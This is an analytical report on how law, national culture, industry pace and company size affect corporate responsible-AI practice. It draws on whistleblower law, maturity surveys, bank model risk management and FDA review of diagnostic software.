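Employees in the United States generally work at will, so an employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason, unless the real reason is illegal, such as race or retaliation for protected whistleblowing. German businesses with more than ten staff normally need a legally recognised reason to dismiss an employee who has worked there for six months. Japanese courts can treat a dismissal as void if it lacks reasonable grounds.

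Stronger protection against dismissal should make it safer to object to a launch, but employees also fear being passed over for promotion, moved to a dull project or left out of meetings. Japanese dismissal law protected Daihatsu's staff throughout the decades in which the company falsified its tests. Job security may also matter less to an American engineer who can quickly find another job than to one whose visa or health insurance depends on their employer.

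Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, whatever the general rules on dismissal. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the models that require the most computing power. It protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

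The EU's rules cover a broader range of people and companies. Its Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff, and requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up an internal reporting channel. If a whistleblower is penalized and sues, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. Since August 2026, the directive has also protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act.

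A reviewer's legal protection therefore depends heavily on what they have found. If Alder and Birch were in California, SB 53 would not help either reviewer, because neither company develops frontier models and an unfair ranking of applicants is not a catastrophic risk under the law. An older, more general California law probably would help, because it protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law to a manager, and ranking qualified applicants over fifty too low may be illegal age discrimination.

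Suppose instead that the software ranked people too low because they had changed careers, which is unfair but probably legal. The reviewer would have no breach to report in California, and perhaps none in the EU. German dismissal law would still make it harder to fire the reviewer for objecting, but it would not require the product manager to delay the launch.

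## Do companies in some countries do more, and is the cause culture or law?

Surveys cannot settle which countries' companies do most on RAI, because the results depend too much on whom the researchers asked and what they counted. European companies came first in a 2021 survey by the consulting firm BCG, as would be expected if strong employee rights led companies to give RAI more priority, but later surveys have put North America, India or the Asia-Pacific region ahead. The evidence on causes is better for privacy than for AI. Privacy law has changed what companies do with personal data, but companies in different countries have responded differently to similar laws.

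### Four surveys of managers and executives

BCG surveyed managers and executives at 1,034 organisations, each with at least 2,000 employees and $500 million in revenue. It combined their answers to 21 questions on matters such as fairness, privacy and safety into a score from 0 to 100 for each organisation. Europe had the highest average score, followed by North America. An organisation's region predicted its score better than its industry did.

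In the 2024 survey by Reuel and colleagues, North American and Asian companies led on organisational maturity (how developed their responsible AI policies, roles and processes were), with Singapore and Japan doing particularly well. Latin America had the lowest average. Reuel and colleagues also write that many Latin American companies were at the "Initial" level, but this cannot be right, because the survey's overall results show no company at that level. Regional averages were similar on operational maturity, which counts the measures a company has fully put into use. Companies with no such measures were most common in Latin America and least common in North America and Europe.

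McKinsey, another consulting firm, has run two surveys that use a scale from 0 to 4. *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* (2025) covers more than 750 leaders in 38 countries. India scored 2.5 and the United States 2.4, against an average of 2.0. McKinsey suggested that companies in both countries might be more aware of the risks, and that American companies might be worried about lawsuits. In *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), the average rose to 2.3 and Asia-Pacific scored highest, which is compatible with India's earlier score because India is in that region.

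| Survey | Sample | Overall result | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, 2021 | 1,034 organisations | 21% in the top group | Europe, then North America |
| Reuel and colleagues, 2024 | 1,000 companies | About 70 out of 100 on organisation, 35 on operation | North America and Asia on organisation, no clear leader on operation |
| McKinsey, 2025 | Over 750 leaders | 2.0 out of 4 | India, then the United States |
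| McKinsey, 2026 | About 500 organisations | 2.3 out of 4 | Asia-Pacific |

### Why the rankings disagree

Some of the change may be real, since BCG's survey predates ChatGPT and companies have had several years since then to hire staff and write policies. But the surveys also covered different kinds of company. Reuel and colleagues, for example, kept only companies that saw AI risks or expected AI regulation. In a country where few companies expect regulation, most of those kept would be companies already worried about the risks, which probably do more than other companies there.

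National samples can also be small. McKinsey's 2025 survey averaged about 20 respondents per country, though India and the United States may have had many more. With 20 respondents and a standard deviation of 0.8, a country's average would have a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 0.35, which is larger than the 0.1 gap between India and the United States.

The comparison also depends on the measure used. In Reuel and colleagues' data, Asia leads on organisational maturity but has little or no lead on operational maturity. McKinsey added a section on AI agents in 2026, so its two surveys did not measure quite the same thing.

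National differences in how people answer questionnaires can also distort comparisons between countries. Anne-Wil Harzing's 2006 study of 26 countries found that people differed in how readily they agreed with statements and chose the ends of a scale. They also gave more extreme answers in their own language than in English. If two companies had identical RAI processes, but one had a modest executive who always chose the description one level lower, that company would score 25 points lower on the organisational score used by Reuel and colleagues.

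Such habits could also explain why BCG found region a better predictor than industry. Each industry includes executives from every region, so their habits partly cancel out, while executives within a region share habits that push its average in one direction. This explanation is plausible because about 55% of organisations in BCG's survey were less advanced than the respondent's overall description of their progress implied, judging by the same person's answers to the 21 detailed questions.

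Researchers can correct for answering habits with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented cases that every respondent rates. If Japanese executives rated Birch, the company that shipped on time despite its reviewer's finding, lower than American executives did, that would show the Japanese executives were applying a stricter standard. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues used this method in 2004 to compare how much say people felt they had in government. Respondents in China rated their own influence higher than respondents in Mexico did, but the correction reversed the order. Reuel and colleagues list several precautions against bias, but not vignettes.

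BCG, McKinsey and Accenture, which helped to fund and run the survey by Reuel and colleagues, all sell advice on responsible AI. When BCG announced its results, its AI division had more than 900 data scientists and engineers working for companies and other organisations. These firms benefit if executives conclude that their companies are behind, or that spending on responsible AI pays off. It is less obvious why they would favour one region, so their commercial interest gives more reason to doubt those conclusions than the ranking of regions.

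### What companies publish

Researchers can avoid the effect of answering habits by studying documents instead of survey responses. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, draws on public material about 2,972 companies, including annual reports, privacy policies and web pages. A language model searched these documents for answers to a fixed set of questions and recorded only explicit statements. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and the foundation invited companies to correct and add to their entries.

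These data mainly measure what companies tell the public. About 44% of the companies said they had an AI strategy, 40% reported oversight by the board or a committee, and 12% reported a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems. Some of the other companies may have had such a policy without publishing it, and some of the 12% may not follow theirs.

Eco-Business' *Asia demonstrates least transparency on AI safeguards for workers* reports that Asian companies published the least about how they protect workers from harms such as surveillance and biased algorithms, while more companies in Europe and North America reported at least some safeguards. Thomson Reuters reported that companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa led on AI governance in an earlier sample of 1,000 companies from the same project, and attributed their lead to regulatory pressure. Only 38% of the American companies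 in that sample had published AI policies.

Asia-Pacific therefore came first in McKinsey's survey of people responsible for AI, while Asia came last on one important part of public disclosure. Both results could be accurate if Asian companies do a good deal internally and publish little of it. Both could also be misleading. European law requires many large companies to publish sustainability reports, which gives a language model more to find. The 1,279 Asian companies are also not a cross-section of Asian business, because the researchers favoured large companies in industries where AI posed greater risks to workers and human rights, and in emerging markets they used indicators of social risk to decide how many companies to take from each country.

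The disclosure data also suggest that a law can influence companies well beyond the countries that pass it. Only 13% of companies said they followed a named AI governance framework, but 53% of those, or roughly 200 companies, cited the EU's AI Act. An American government framework and a set of international technical standards came next, at 12% and 10%. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO note that nearly half of the companies operated outside the EU. The Act can still apply to them if they sell AI systems in the EU or people there use the results. If a company in Seoul changes its practices because of European law, a comparison of South Korea with Germany will understate the law's effect.

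### Studies of national culture

None of these surveys measured national culture. More direct evidence comes from studies of practitioners, several of which Deng and colleagues review. In Norway, for example, practitioners stressed fair results and wanted users to have a say in design. Deng and colleagues connect this to the country's tradition of participatory design, in which the people who will use a system help to design it.

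They attribute the finding to Akbar, Khan and colleagues (2024), but *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* combined a literature review with a questionnaire to rank the obstacles to trustworthy AI. The top-ranked obstacles included a lack of accountable leaders and a lack of ethics audits. The paper's abstract does not mention Norway or participatory design, so it is a weak basis for a claim about Norwegian culture.

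The tradition is real, but law helped establish it. In the early 1970s, researchers worked with Norway's Iron and Metal Workers' Union to give its members influence over new computer systems. A 1977 law on the working environment then gave employees the right to take part in designing systems that affected their work. A Norwegian engineer who consults users today may think of it as the normal way to work, but classing that habit as culture and not law would be somewhat arbitrary.

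Deng and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Di Di of Santa Clara University, who compared technology workers in China and the United States. The Americans worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality. The Chinese workers were more optimistic and saw big data and AI as a way to reduce income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign of low RAI awareness in China and add that wider acceptance of government surveillance seems to have made practitioners there less aware of privacy.

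The conclusion about privacy may be right, although workers in China may also be reluctant to criticise government technology to a researcher. The conclusion about fairness is harder to accept, because income gaps between regions are a fairness issue too, and the two groups may have noticed different inequalities. A study that treated regional inequality as the standard concern might have found low awareness among Americans.

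In a later study, *Navigating ethical boundaries*, Di and Nishikawa (2025) interviewed 98 technology workers in China and the United States about conflicts between their own principles and their companies' practices. Workers in both countries used the same three strategies: they accepted the demands of the market, compromised their personal ethics, or upheld and criticised ethical guidelines. How they used these strategies differed between the countries. The sample is large for an interview study but far too small to represent technology workers in either country.

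Generalisations about Asia are even riskier. Deng and colleagues cite several studies in which Asian practitioners were enthusiastic about technology and played down RAI, often because their organisations put innovation before ethics. But studies of Western companies also report that RAI gets low priority, so low priority cannot explain a difference between the regions. In the survey by Reuel and colleagues, however, executives at Asian companies selected an average of 4.99 out of 13 possible AI risks as relevant, compared with 4.32 in Europe and 4.19 in North America. Executives and engineers may see things differently, and "Asia" here includes countries as different as Japan and India.

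### Privacy law and government principles

Practitioners often give a legal explanation. Deng and colleagues found consistently higher RAI awareness in studies of Europeans, who frequently mentioned EU regulation. Practitioners in Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, France, Denmark, Norway and Finland often said their knowledge, especially of privacy and security, came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that Norway also applies. Many practitioners in the United States and Britain had first heard of RAI through company policies and public debate.

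Britain is hard to explain by law alone. It applied the GDPR as an EU member and kept very similar rules after leaving, so one might expect its practitioners to sound like German ones. However, the review discusses British and American practitioners together, which may hide differences between them.

Studies in Australia found that the government's voluntary AI Ethics Principles had influenced practitioners' awareness of fairness, transparency, explainability, accountability and contestability. The principles use "contestability" to mean that people can challenge a decision made with AI. The word is unusual, so Australian practitioners who use it probably got it directly or indirectly from the government. A government can therefore affect how practitioners think about RAI without threatening fines, though knowing the vocabulary does not give a reviewer the authority to delay a launch.

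Law also helps explain which parts of RAI get attention. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, and privacy came first in all of them. BCG found that organisations worked on data and privacy first, and noted that regulations often require this work. Privacy law would lead companies to favour privacy over fairness, which a general culture of responsibility would not obviously do. However, many countries have long-standing laws against discrimination, and only 29% of the executives Reuel and colleagues surveyed selected discrimination as a relevant AI risk, compared with 51% for privacy and data governance.

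Reuel and colleagues asked executives whether their companies were subject to AI-specific regulation or legal liability, or expected to be. Their published figures fit better with the conclusion that companies with greater exposure had higher maturity. However, they report the opposite, which seems to count against the legal explanation, and suggest that regulation makes the work more complicated.

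This can be checked because a regression line always passes through the averages of the two variables. The line for organisational maturity starts at 74.9 points and falls by 2.13 for each step up in the answers about regulation. The average maturity score was about 69.9, so the average answer must have been about 2.35. There are two natural ways to number the answers:

- If "already subject to regulation" is 1, "within three years" 2, "within five years" 3, "no" 4 and "unsure" 5, the average is about 2.3.
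- If the numbers rise with exposure, from "no" as 1 to "already subject to regulation" as 4, the average is about 2.7.

The first numbering fits and reverses the meaning of the result, so companies that expected no regulation would score about six points lower than those already subject to it. This would not prove that regulation raises maturity, since companies with more RAI staff may be better at recognising which laws apply to them.

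### How to separate law from culture

One test would be to compare offices of the same multinational. If Alder had engineering teams in Munich and Texas, they would share a chief executive, written policy and budget process, so a difference between them would probably not come from the company as a whole. It could come from either law or culture, though, because Germany and Texas differ in both. Comparing teams in Finland and Portugal would be more informative, because the GDPR applies in both countries. If those teams treated personal data differently, the text of the law could not be the reason, though stricter enforcement in one country could be.

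Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. Alder might follow the strictest law in all its offices because running several versions of a product is expensive. Its teams would then behave alike even though the law had changed how they all worked.

*Privacy on the Ground* (2015), by the legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, compares corporate privacy practices in the United States, Germany, Britain, France and Spain, using interviews with people responsible for privacy at companies in each country. The strongest practices were in Germany and the United States, which had very different laws and cultures. Companies in France and Spain concentrated more on complying with formal rules, although their national laws implemented the same EU directive as Germany's.

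Bamberger and Mulligan emphasised the style of regulation in explaining this pattern. Germany and the United States had broader, more ambiguous requirements, which left companies to work out what protecting privacy meant in practice, while the more detailed rules in France and Spain encouraged paperwork. The pattern does not fit a simple split between strict European law and weak American law, or between European and American culture. The research relied on interviews, came before the GDPR and was not about AI.

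The other approach is to follow the same companies before and after a new law, alongside similar companies that the law does not cover. Suppose German companies delayed 10% of the releases in which a reviewer had found a fairness problem before a new law, and 30% after it. If the figure rose from 10% to 15% in a comparable country without the law, the law's effect would be about 15 percentage points. This estimate assumes that, without the law, both countries would have changed by the same amount. It would be too low if companies had started preparing early, which is likely, since Deng and colleagues found that the prospect of regulation often leads companies to write policies and assign staff.

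The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used before and after GDPR enforcement began in May 2018. These suppliers provide services such as advertising and traffic measurement, and often receive visitors' personal data. One week after enforcement began, websites' use of them had fallen by 15% for visitors from the EU. National culture does not change in a week, so the law was almost certainly the cause. By the end of 2018 the overall reduction had disappeared, but it persisted for advertising suppliers, which regulators had scrutinised most.

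## Does the slower pace of finance and healthcare help responsible AI?

A slower pace probably helps a little, mainly because it leaves time for checks that someone already has the authority to carry out. Large US banks have had such checks for statistical models since at least 2011, and regulators assess many medical devices before anyone can sell them. Neither was designed for RAI, and the results are mixed. In the survey by Reuel and colleagues, banks were about as likely as software companies to have fully implemented most of their RAI measures, while healthcare companies were less likely.

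### P13, P9 and Silicon Valley

P13, who worked in finance, said the company was not "constantly trying to be at the cutting edge" and thought the slower pace made it easier to build RAI into the company's work. P9, also in finance, gave a different reason for taking care: people trust a bank less once it has damaged its brand. Wang and colleagues thought customers' opinions of RAI mattered more in healthcare and finance than elsewhere, but they had only three participants from finance and one from healthcare.

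P13 was contrasting finance with technology companies. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied such companies for *Owning Ethics* (2019), interviewing people in Silicon Valley whose job was to deal with ethics. They described three common beliefs that got in the way:

- Meritocracy is the belief that talented people can work out ethical problems for themselves.
- Technological solutionism is the belief that a better tool will fix them.
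- Market fundamentalism is the belief that a company can only do as much about ethics as the market allows.

The reviewer at Birch, the invented company that shipped on time, might run into all three. The engineers would say they had already thought about fairness, someone would offer to write a script to check for it, and the product manager would point out that a rival was launching the same week.

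P13's other remarks make the contrast less clear. P13 doubted that any company would care much about fairness "until it starts hurting their wallets", which is close to market fundamentalism. P13 also said that thousands of teams were working on thousands of models at any time, so RAI staff could not join every project from the start. About 80% of the models were proofs of concept that the company never used. P13's company therefore seems to build models fairly quickly. The slow part may be putting a working model into use with customers, which is where banks have their controls.

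### Three causes that occur together

Finance and healthcare combine a slow pace with established controls and powerful regulators, so a good RAI record in either industry could have any of these causes. They do lead to different predictions:

- If slowness is the cause, slow companies should do well even without special controls, because a three-week delay costs little when nobody is racing.
- If existing controls are the cause, companies should do well on the kinds of model that the controls were designed for, and worse on new kinds.
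- If fear of the regulator is the cause, companies should do most where inspectors are looking, and cut back when inspectors lose interest.

A slow industry can also prolong unfair treatment, because it takes longer to withdraw a bad model. For years, American laboratories used formulas that gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function than other patients with the same test results. This could delay their referral for a transplant. Two professional bodies recommended a formula without race in 2021, more than twenty years after one of the main race-adjusted formulas was published. These formulas were simple equations, not AI, but hospitals could be just as slow to replace an AI model.

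### A credit model at a large bank

A large US bank that builds a machine-learning model to decide who gets a credit card would normally put it through model risk management. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described this process in their 2011 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known to bankers as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2, replaced it on April 17, 2026, but the main steps are still recognisable in the 2011 text.

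The bank adds the model to its inventory, a list of all the models it is using or developing, with enough information to understand the risks of each. A responsible AI check could start here with one extra field that records whether the model affects what individual people can get. A model that isn't on the list will probably miss the later checks.

In **independent validation**, someone other than the developers examines the model's design and data, and compares its predictions with what happened. Among customers to whom the model gave a 5% chance of default, for example, about 5% should have defaulted. A responsible AI check can use the same data, split by group. Suppose the model predicts defaults well but would approve 60% of men and 42% of women. The ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.70, and American analysts often treat anything below 0.80 as a warning sign. The validator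 finds that one variable, years of unbroken employment, penalises people who have taken parental leave. Removing the variable raises the ratio to 0.85, and the model predicts defaults almost as well as before.

**Approval.** A bank generally validates a model before first using it. If there is an urgent business need, it can use the model before validation, but it should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Here the bank could refuse approval until the developers remove the employment variable.

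**Monitoring.** The bank keeps checking the model as its customers and the economy change, and adjusts or rebuilds the model if its performance worsens. The bank could repeat the comparison of approval rates every quarter.

The most useful part of this for RAI is what supervisors call "effective challenge". The people who criticise a model should have the expertise to do so, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to bring about changes. Birch's reviewer had the expertise and perhaps the independence, but clearly lacked the standing. The same principles apply to models that a bank buys, even if the supplier keeps the code secret, so a bank can insist on a fairness test from a supplier that would never have run one otherwise.

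However, model risk management doesn't require a fairness test. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and a model that turns down too many women may still be profitable. The 2011 guidance listed damage to a bank's reputation among the possible consequences, but the 2026 text doesn't mention reputation, which was P9's main concern. The reason to test for fairness comes mostly from a separate law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits lenders from discriminating by sex, race and several other characteristics. Model risk management provides a stage for running the test and someone with the authority to act on the result.

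In 2019, customers complained that Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the Apple Card, had given women lower credit limits than their husbands. New York's financial regulator analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. The bank had kept the records needed to settle the question, but it had already suffered bad publicity, so a bank that can defend its model to a regulator may still lose customers' trust.

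### What US bank supervisors expect in 2026

Supervisors have loosened their expectations for ordinary models. Under SR 26-2, a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for failing to follow the guidance, although supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets; the 2011 version stated no such threshold, according to the consulting firm Management Solutions. The agencies also wrote that good validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how a bank organises its risk management, though they still warn about conflicts of interest between developers and validators. A bank could still use the new wording to justify having its validators report to the head of the business whose models they check.

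Oversight of fairness in particular has weakened. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing the new guidance, withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance issues, including fair lending. In July 2025, the OCC had already told its examiners to stop checking for disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that is neutral on paper puts one group at a disadvantage, as with the employment variable in the credit-card example.

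Bank supervisors have become more interested in AI generally. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that they had begun asking about it in routine examinations by June. In September, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A framework for examiners from the OCC (2026) covers what the agency calls "Super Intelligence", including its use in credit decisions, and extends model risk management to it.

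Much of the regulatory interest in AI is in risks other than unfairness. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported in October that regulators were stepping up scrutiny of AI because of worries about financial stability. In Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asks regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, also citing AI-enabled risks. If banks focus on what examiners ask about, they may add security and resilience staff while leaving fairness reviews as they are.

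The change in guidance also gives researchers a way to test whether banks review their models out of fear of criticism. They could count the validators at large banks, and the models those validators sent back, before and after April 2026. A sharp fall would suggest that fear had kept the reviews going. If the numbers held steady, the reviews might have become part of the culture, or banks might have found that the reviews save money. Such a study would have to wait a year or two, because banks are unlikely to dismantle fifteen-year-old departments in a few months.

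### A diagnostic tool in a clinic

In medicine, an outside regulator often decides whether a company can sell a tool. In 2018, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images.

The tool's developer had to specify that it was for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of this kind of damage. The developer then tested a fixed version of the software in a trial of 900 people at ten primary care sites. The targets, set in advance, were to detect more than 85% of people with more than mild disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. The software detected about 87% and correctly cleared about 91%.

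A trial like this is a good place to check fairness, because the developer can recruit enough people from each group and report each group's results. But a trial large enough to measure overall accuracy may be much too small to measure accuracy within each group. If only 20 people in a minority group have the disease, a detection rate of 87% has a 95% margin of error of about ±15 percentage points. The tool might work as well for that group as for others, or it might miss more than a quarter of the group's cases.

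Once the FDA has authorised a tool, each clinic decides whether to use it. A careful clinic would first run it on its own patients without acting on the results, and compare those results with a specialist's readings. It would then track, for each group of patients, the software's errors and how often it failed to read an image. If the developer wants to change the software significantly, it generally needs another FDA review, unless the agency has already approved a plan for such changes. The review requirement makes it harder to release a careless update, but can also delay a correction for bias.

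IDx-DR went through more testing than most medical AI. Many devices reach the market after their developers show they are substantially equivalent to an existing one, often without a new trial like IDx-DR's. Other tools used in hospitals never go through FDA review. One was a model that Epic, a medical records software company, provided to hundreds of American hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2021, it missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis.

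In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a fairness problem in another widely used tool. It selected patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the tool underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

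Hospitals could find such problems by testing their models, but many don't. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, of which 65% used AI or other predictive models. Among those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Despite healthcare's reputation for caution, testing for bias isn't routine, even for tools that affect who gets treatment.

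### Industry results in the surveys

If a slower pace were a large advantage, finance and healthcare should do clearly better than technology companies in surveys of RAI. The table combines the results for the two highest levels, "Managed" and "Optimized", in the survey by Reuel and colleagues. Organisational maturity covers policies, roles and processes, and operational maturity covers measures fully in use.

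| Industry | Top two levels, organisational | Top two levels, operational | Lowest level, operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 71% | 17% | 15% |
| Capital markets | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| Insurance | 63% | 6% | 11% |
| Healthcare | 75% | 6% | 10% |
| Life sciences | 84% | 0% | 6% |
| Software and platforms | 77% | 15% | 11% |
| High tech | 70% | 12% | 4% |
| All industries | 72% | 7% | 9% |

Banks have the highest share in the top two operational levels, but each industry has only about 50 companies. Those levels include 9 of 53 banks and 8 of 55 software companies, a difference of about 2 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of roughly 14 points. Banks are also more likely than average to be at the lowest level, so a customer cannot assume that a particular bank is careful.

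Larger groups give a more reliable comparison. Banking, capital markets and insurance together have 16 of 142 companies (11%) in the top two levels. Software and high tech have 14 of 104 (13%), so finance has no detectable lead over technology. Healthcare and life sciences have 3 of 102 (3%), and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. About half of the healthcare and life sciences companies are at the middle level, "Determined".

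Life sciences, which includes drug makers, has the highest share of companies at the top two levels of organisational maturity but none at the top two levels of operational maturity. Reuel and colleagues think regulation probably helps explain the high organisational maturity of healthcare and life sciences. If so, regulation may have led these companies to create policies and committees faster than working safeguards, as the theory of decoupling would predict. But operational maturity is scored more strictly, which exaggerates this contrast.

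Other industries that seldom race to launch AI products don't support P13's claim very well either. In public services, natural resources and utilities, only 2 of 160 organisations (1%) reached the top two operational levels, compared with 7% overall. But organisations in these industries were also less likely than average to be at the lowest level. A slow pace may help organisations avoid neglecting RAI entirely without giving them much reason to do it thoroughly. Which industries count as slow is a judgement, and a different choice might change the result.

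The operational score may also slightly understate the maturity of cautious companies. Each additional risk that an executive selected as relevant was associated with a score about 0.65 points lower. If bankers are trained to notice more risks, their companies will look a little less mature for that reason, though even five more risks would correspond to a score only about three points lower.

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, financial services shared the lead with technology, media and telecommunications. McKinsey attributed both groups' lead to stronger risk management and better data. This fits the explanation based on controls, but is hard to reconcile with the one based on pace, because finance is supposed to be slow and technology fast. Technology companies may have reached a similar position in another way, such as by having more engineers who can build and run the tests.

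### Law as a motive and an obstacle

The earlier recalculation that reversed Reuel and colleagues' finding on regulation and organisational maturity gives the same result for operational maturity. With the answers numbered from most to least exposed, the average answer is 2.34, and the fitted line gives an average maturity score of 41.94 − 2.30 × 2.34, or 36.6. A separate regression in the paper, on the number of risks companies selected, also implies an average of 36.6. Numbering the answers in the opposite direction gives 33.5, which does not match.

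On this reading, companies already subject to AI regulation scored about 7 points higher on operational maturity than companies that expected none. But exposure to regulation accounts for only about 2% of the variation in operational scores and 3% in organisational scores. The regressions also don't control for industry, country or company size, so regulated companies might score higher because more of them are banks or because they are larger.

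Interviews help explain why the link is so weak. Two of the finance participants in the study by Wang and colleagues drew opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty about future law. P13's company already followed stricter rules than the law required, in case the law changed. P4 thought companies had a reason not to go beyond the law, because voluntary measures might conflict with future laws. P8, who worked in entertainment, said companies might also go beyond the law to show regulators that they could act responsibly without stricter rules.

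Five participants said that regulation, real or imagined, made RAI work harder. One was P1, the only participant from healthcare. None was among the three from finance, although the paper withholds P11's industry. Their most concrete complaint was that the law may prevent companies from collecting the data they need to check for bias. For example, a company can't find out whether a model treats women unfairly without knowing which applicants are women. P15's company got around this by collecting pronouns instead of gender.

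American lenders face a version of this problem. Mortgage lenders generally have to collect data on applicants' race and sex, so they can compare outcomes directly. For most other loans, including credit cards, lenders generally may not ask. This restriction comes from the same Act that gives the bank in the earlier example its main reason to test for discrimination. The bank could not look up that it had approved 60% of men and 42% of women. It would have to estimate sex from first names, and race from surnames and addresses, which would make the test less accurate.

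Testing can also create legal risk. P8 said companies were unsure whether doing RAI work might expose them to such risk, and worried about what a lawsuit could reveal. These worries have some basis in lending. American law protects the results of certain tests that lenders run on themselves, but generally not a statistical analysis of their existing loan records. A bank that finds a gap in approval rates through such an analysis may therefore have to give it to someone suing the bank. A cautious lawyer might advise against running the analysis, and a slow, careful company may be especially likely to take that advice.

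Some of these obstacles come from uncertainty about the law, which is easier to deal with than a prohibition. P12, who worked in social media, had more productive conversations with company lawyers after reading research on how the law applied to particular fairness methods.

### Generative AI and the end of slow adoption

P13 spoke to Wang and colleagues in summer 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and finance may have stopped being slow since then. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of financial firms said they already used AI. HSBC uses it to check about 1.35 billion transactions a month for signs of crime. In the United States, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, according to the federal office for health information technology.

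AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, were still at an early stage across industries in mid-2026. *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, from the trade publication IDM, reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in which 12% said their organisations were scaling up agents in IT, the most common area. The industries may therefore differ less in their use of agents so far than P13's contrast with technology companies suggests.

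If banks do well because they have spent years learning to check statistical models, they should find generative AI, which produces text, images or code, harder to manage. *Scratching the Surface of Responsible AI in Financial Services* (Skouloudis and Venkatraman, 2025) found roughly this in interviews with 15 professionals, nearly all at financial institutions in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, France and Switzerland. Several described mature controls for older forms of machine learning, which one security officer's stock exchange had been using for 10 to 15 years. But all the interviewees were concerned about managing the risks of generative AI, and several called it their biggest responsible AI concern.

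Their difficulties match the steps of model risk management. A validator can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but has no single outcome to compare a chatbot's answers with. Four interviewees called AI a "black box", and seven found it hard to determine who was accountable when something went wrong. Suppliers sometimes switched on new AI features by default, which limits the use of a bank's model inventory because models can be added without the bank's knowledge. A supplier's change to a model could also require a bank to revise its own safeguards.

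American supervisors seem to agree that the old controls don't transfer easily. They left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because they considered both new and changing quickly, but told banks to work out their own suitable controls for them. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. A bank could therefore have a rigorous process for its credit-card model and a much weaker one for the chatbot that explains its decisions to customers.

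Skouloudis and Venkatraman spent about half of each interview on obstacles and how to overcome them, so they naturally heard about many. They recruited partly from one researcher's contacts and had no comparison group outside finance, so their interviews can't show whether banks find generative AI harder to manage than technology companies do.

They did, however, hear about one case in which slowness clearly helped. A Dutch organisation blocked Microsoft's generative AI tools because many of the features were switched on by default. Its staff spent six months assessing the risks before allowing anyone to use the tools. A software company whose rivals were already using them might have found it much harder to go without a popular product for that long, which is P13's point. But the Dutch organisation also needed staff who could assess the risks and someone with the authority to keep the tools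 switched off.

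## Do large companies give responsible AI more priority than small ones?

Large companies can usually do more responsible AI work than small ones, because they have more staff and can spread the costs more widely. There is little evidence that they give it more priority when it conflicts with a launch or a sale. Surveys can fail to separate capacity from priority because they mostly count policies, training and formal processes, which a large company may have whatever its priorities.

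### Training staff or hiring experts

The claim about size comes from P9, who worked at a very large financial company. Wang and colleagues report P9 saying that start-ups may try to hire people who already have RAI expertise. P9's own company taught RAI to its existing staff because it hoped to keep them for a long time and could afford to train them.

The economics are plausible. Suppose training an engineer costs $2,000 and saves the company $1,000 a year in mistakes. A company that keeps the engineer for eight years gains $6,000. A start-up that may run out of money in 18 months would probably lose $500, and might do better to pay a consultant for a week.

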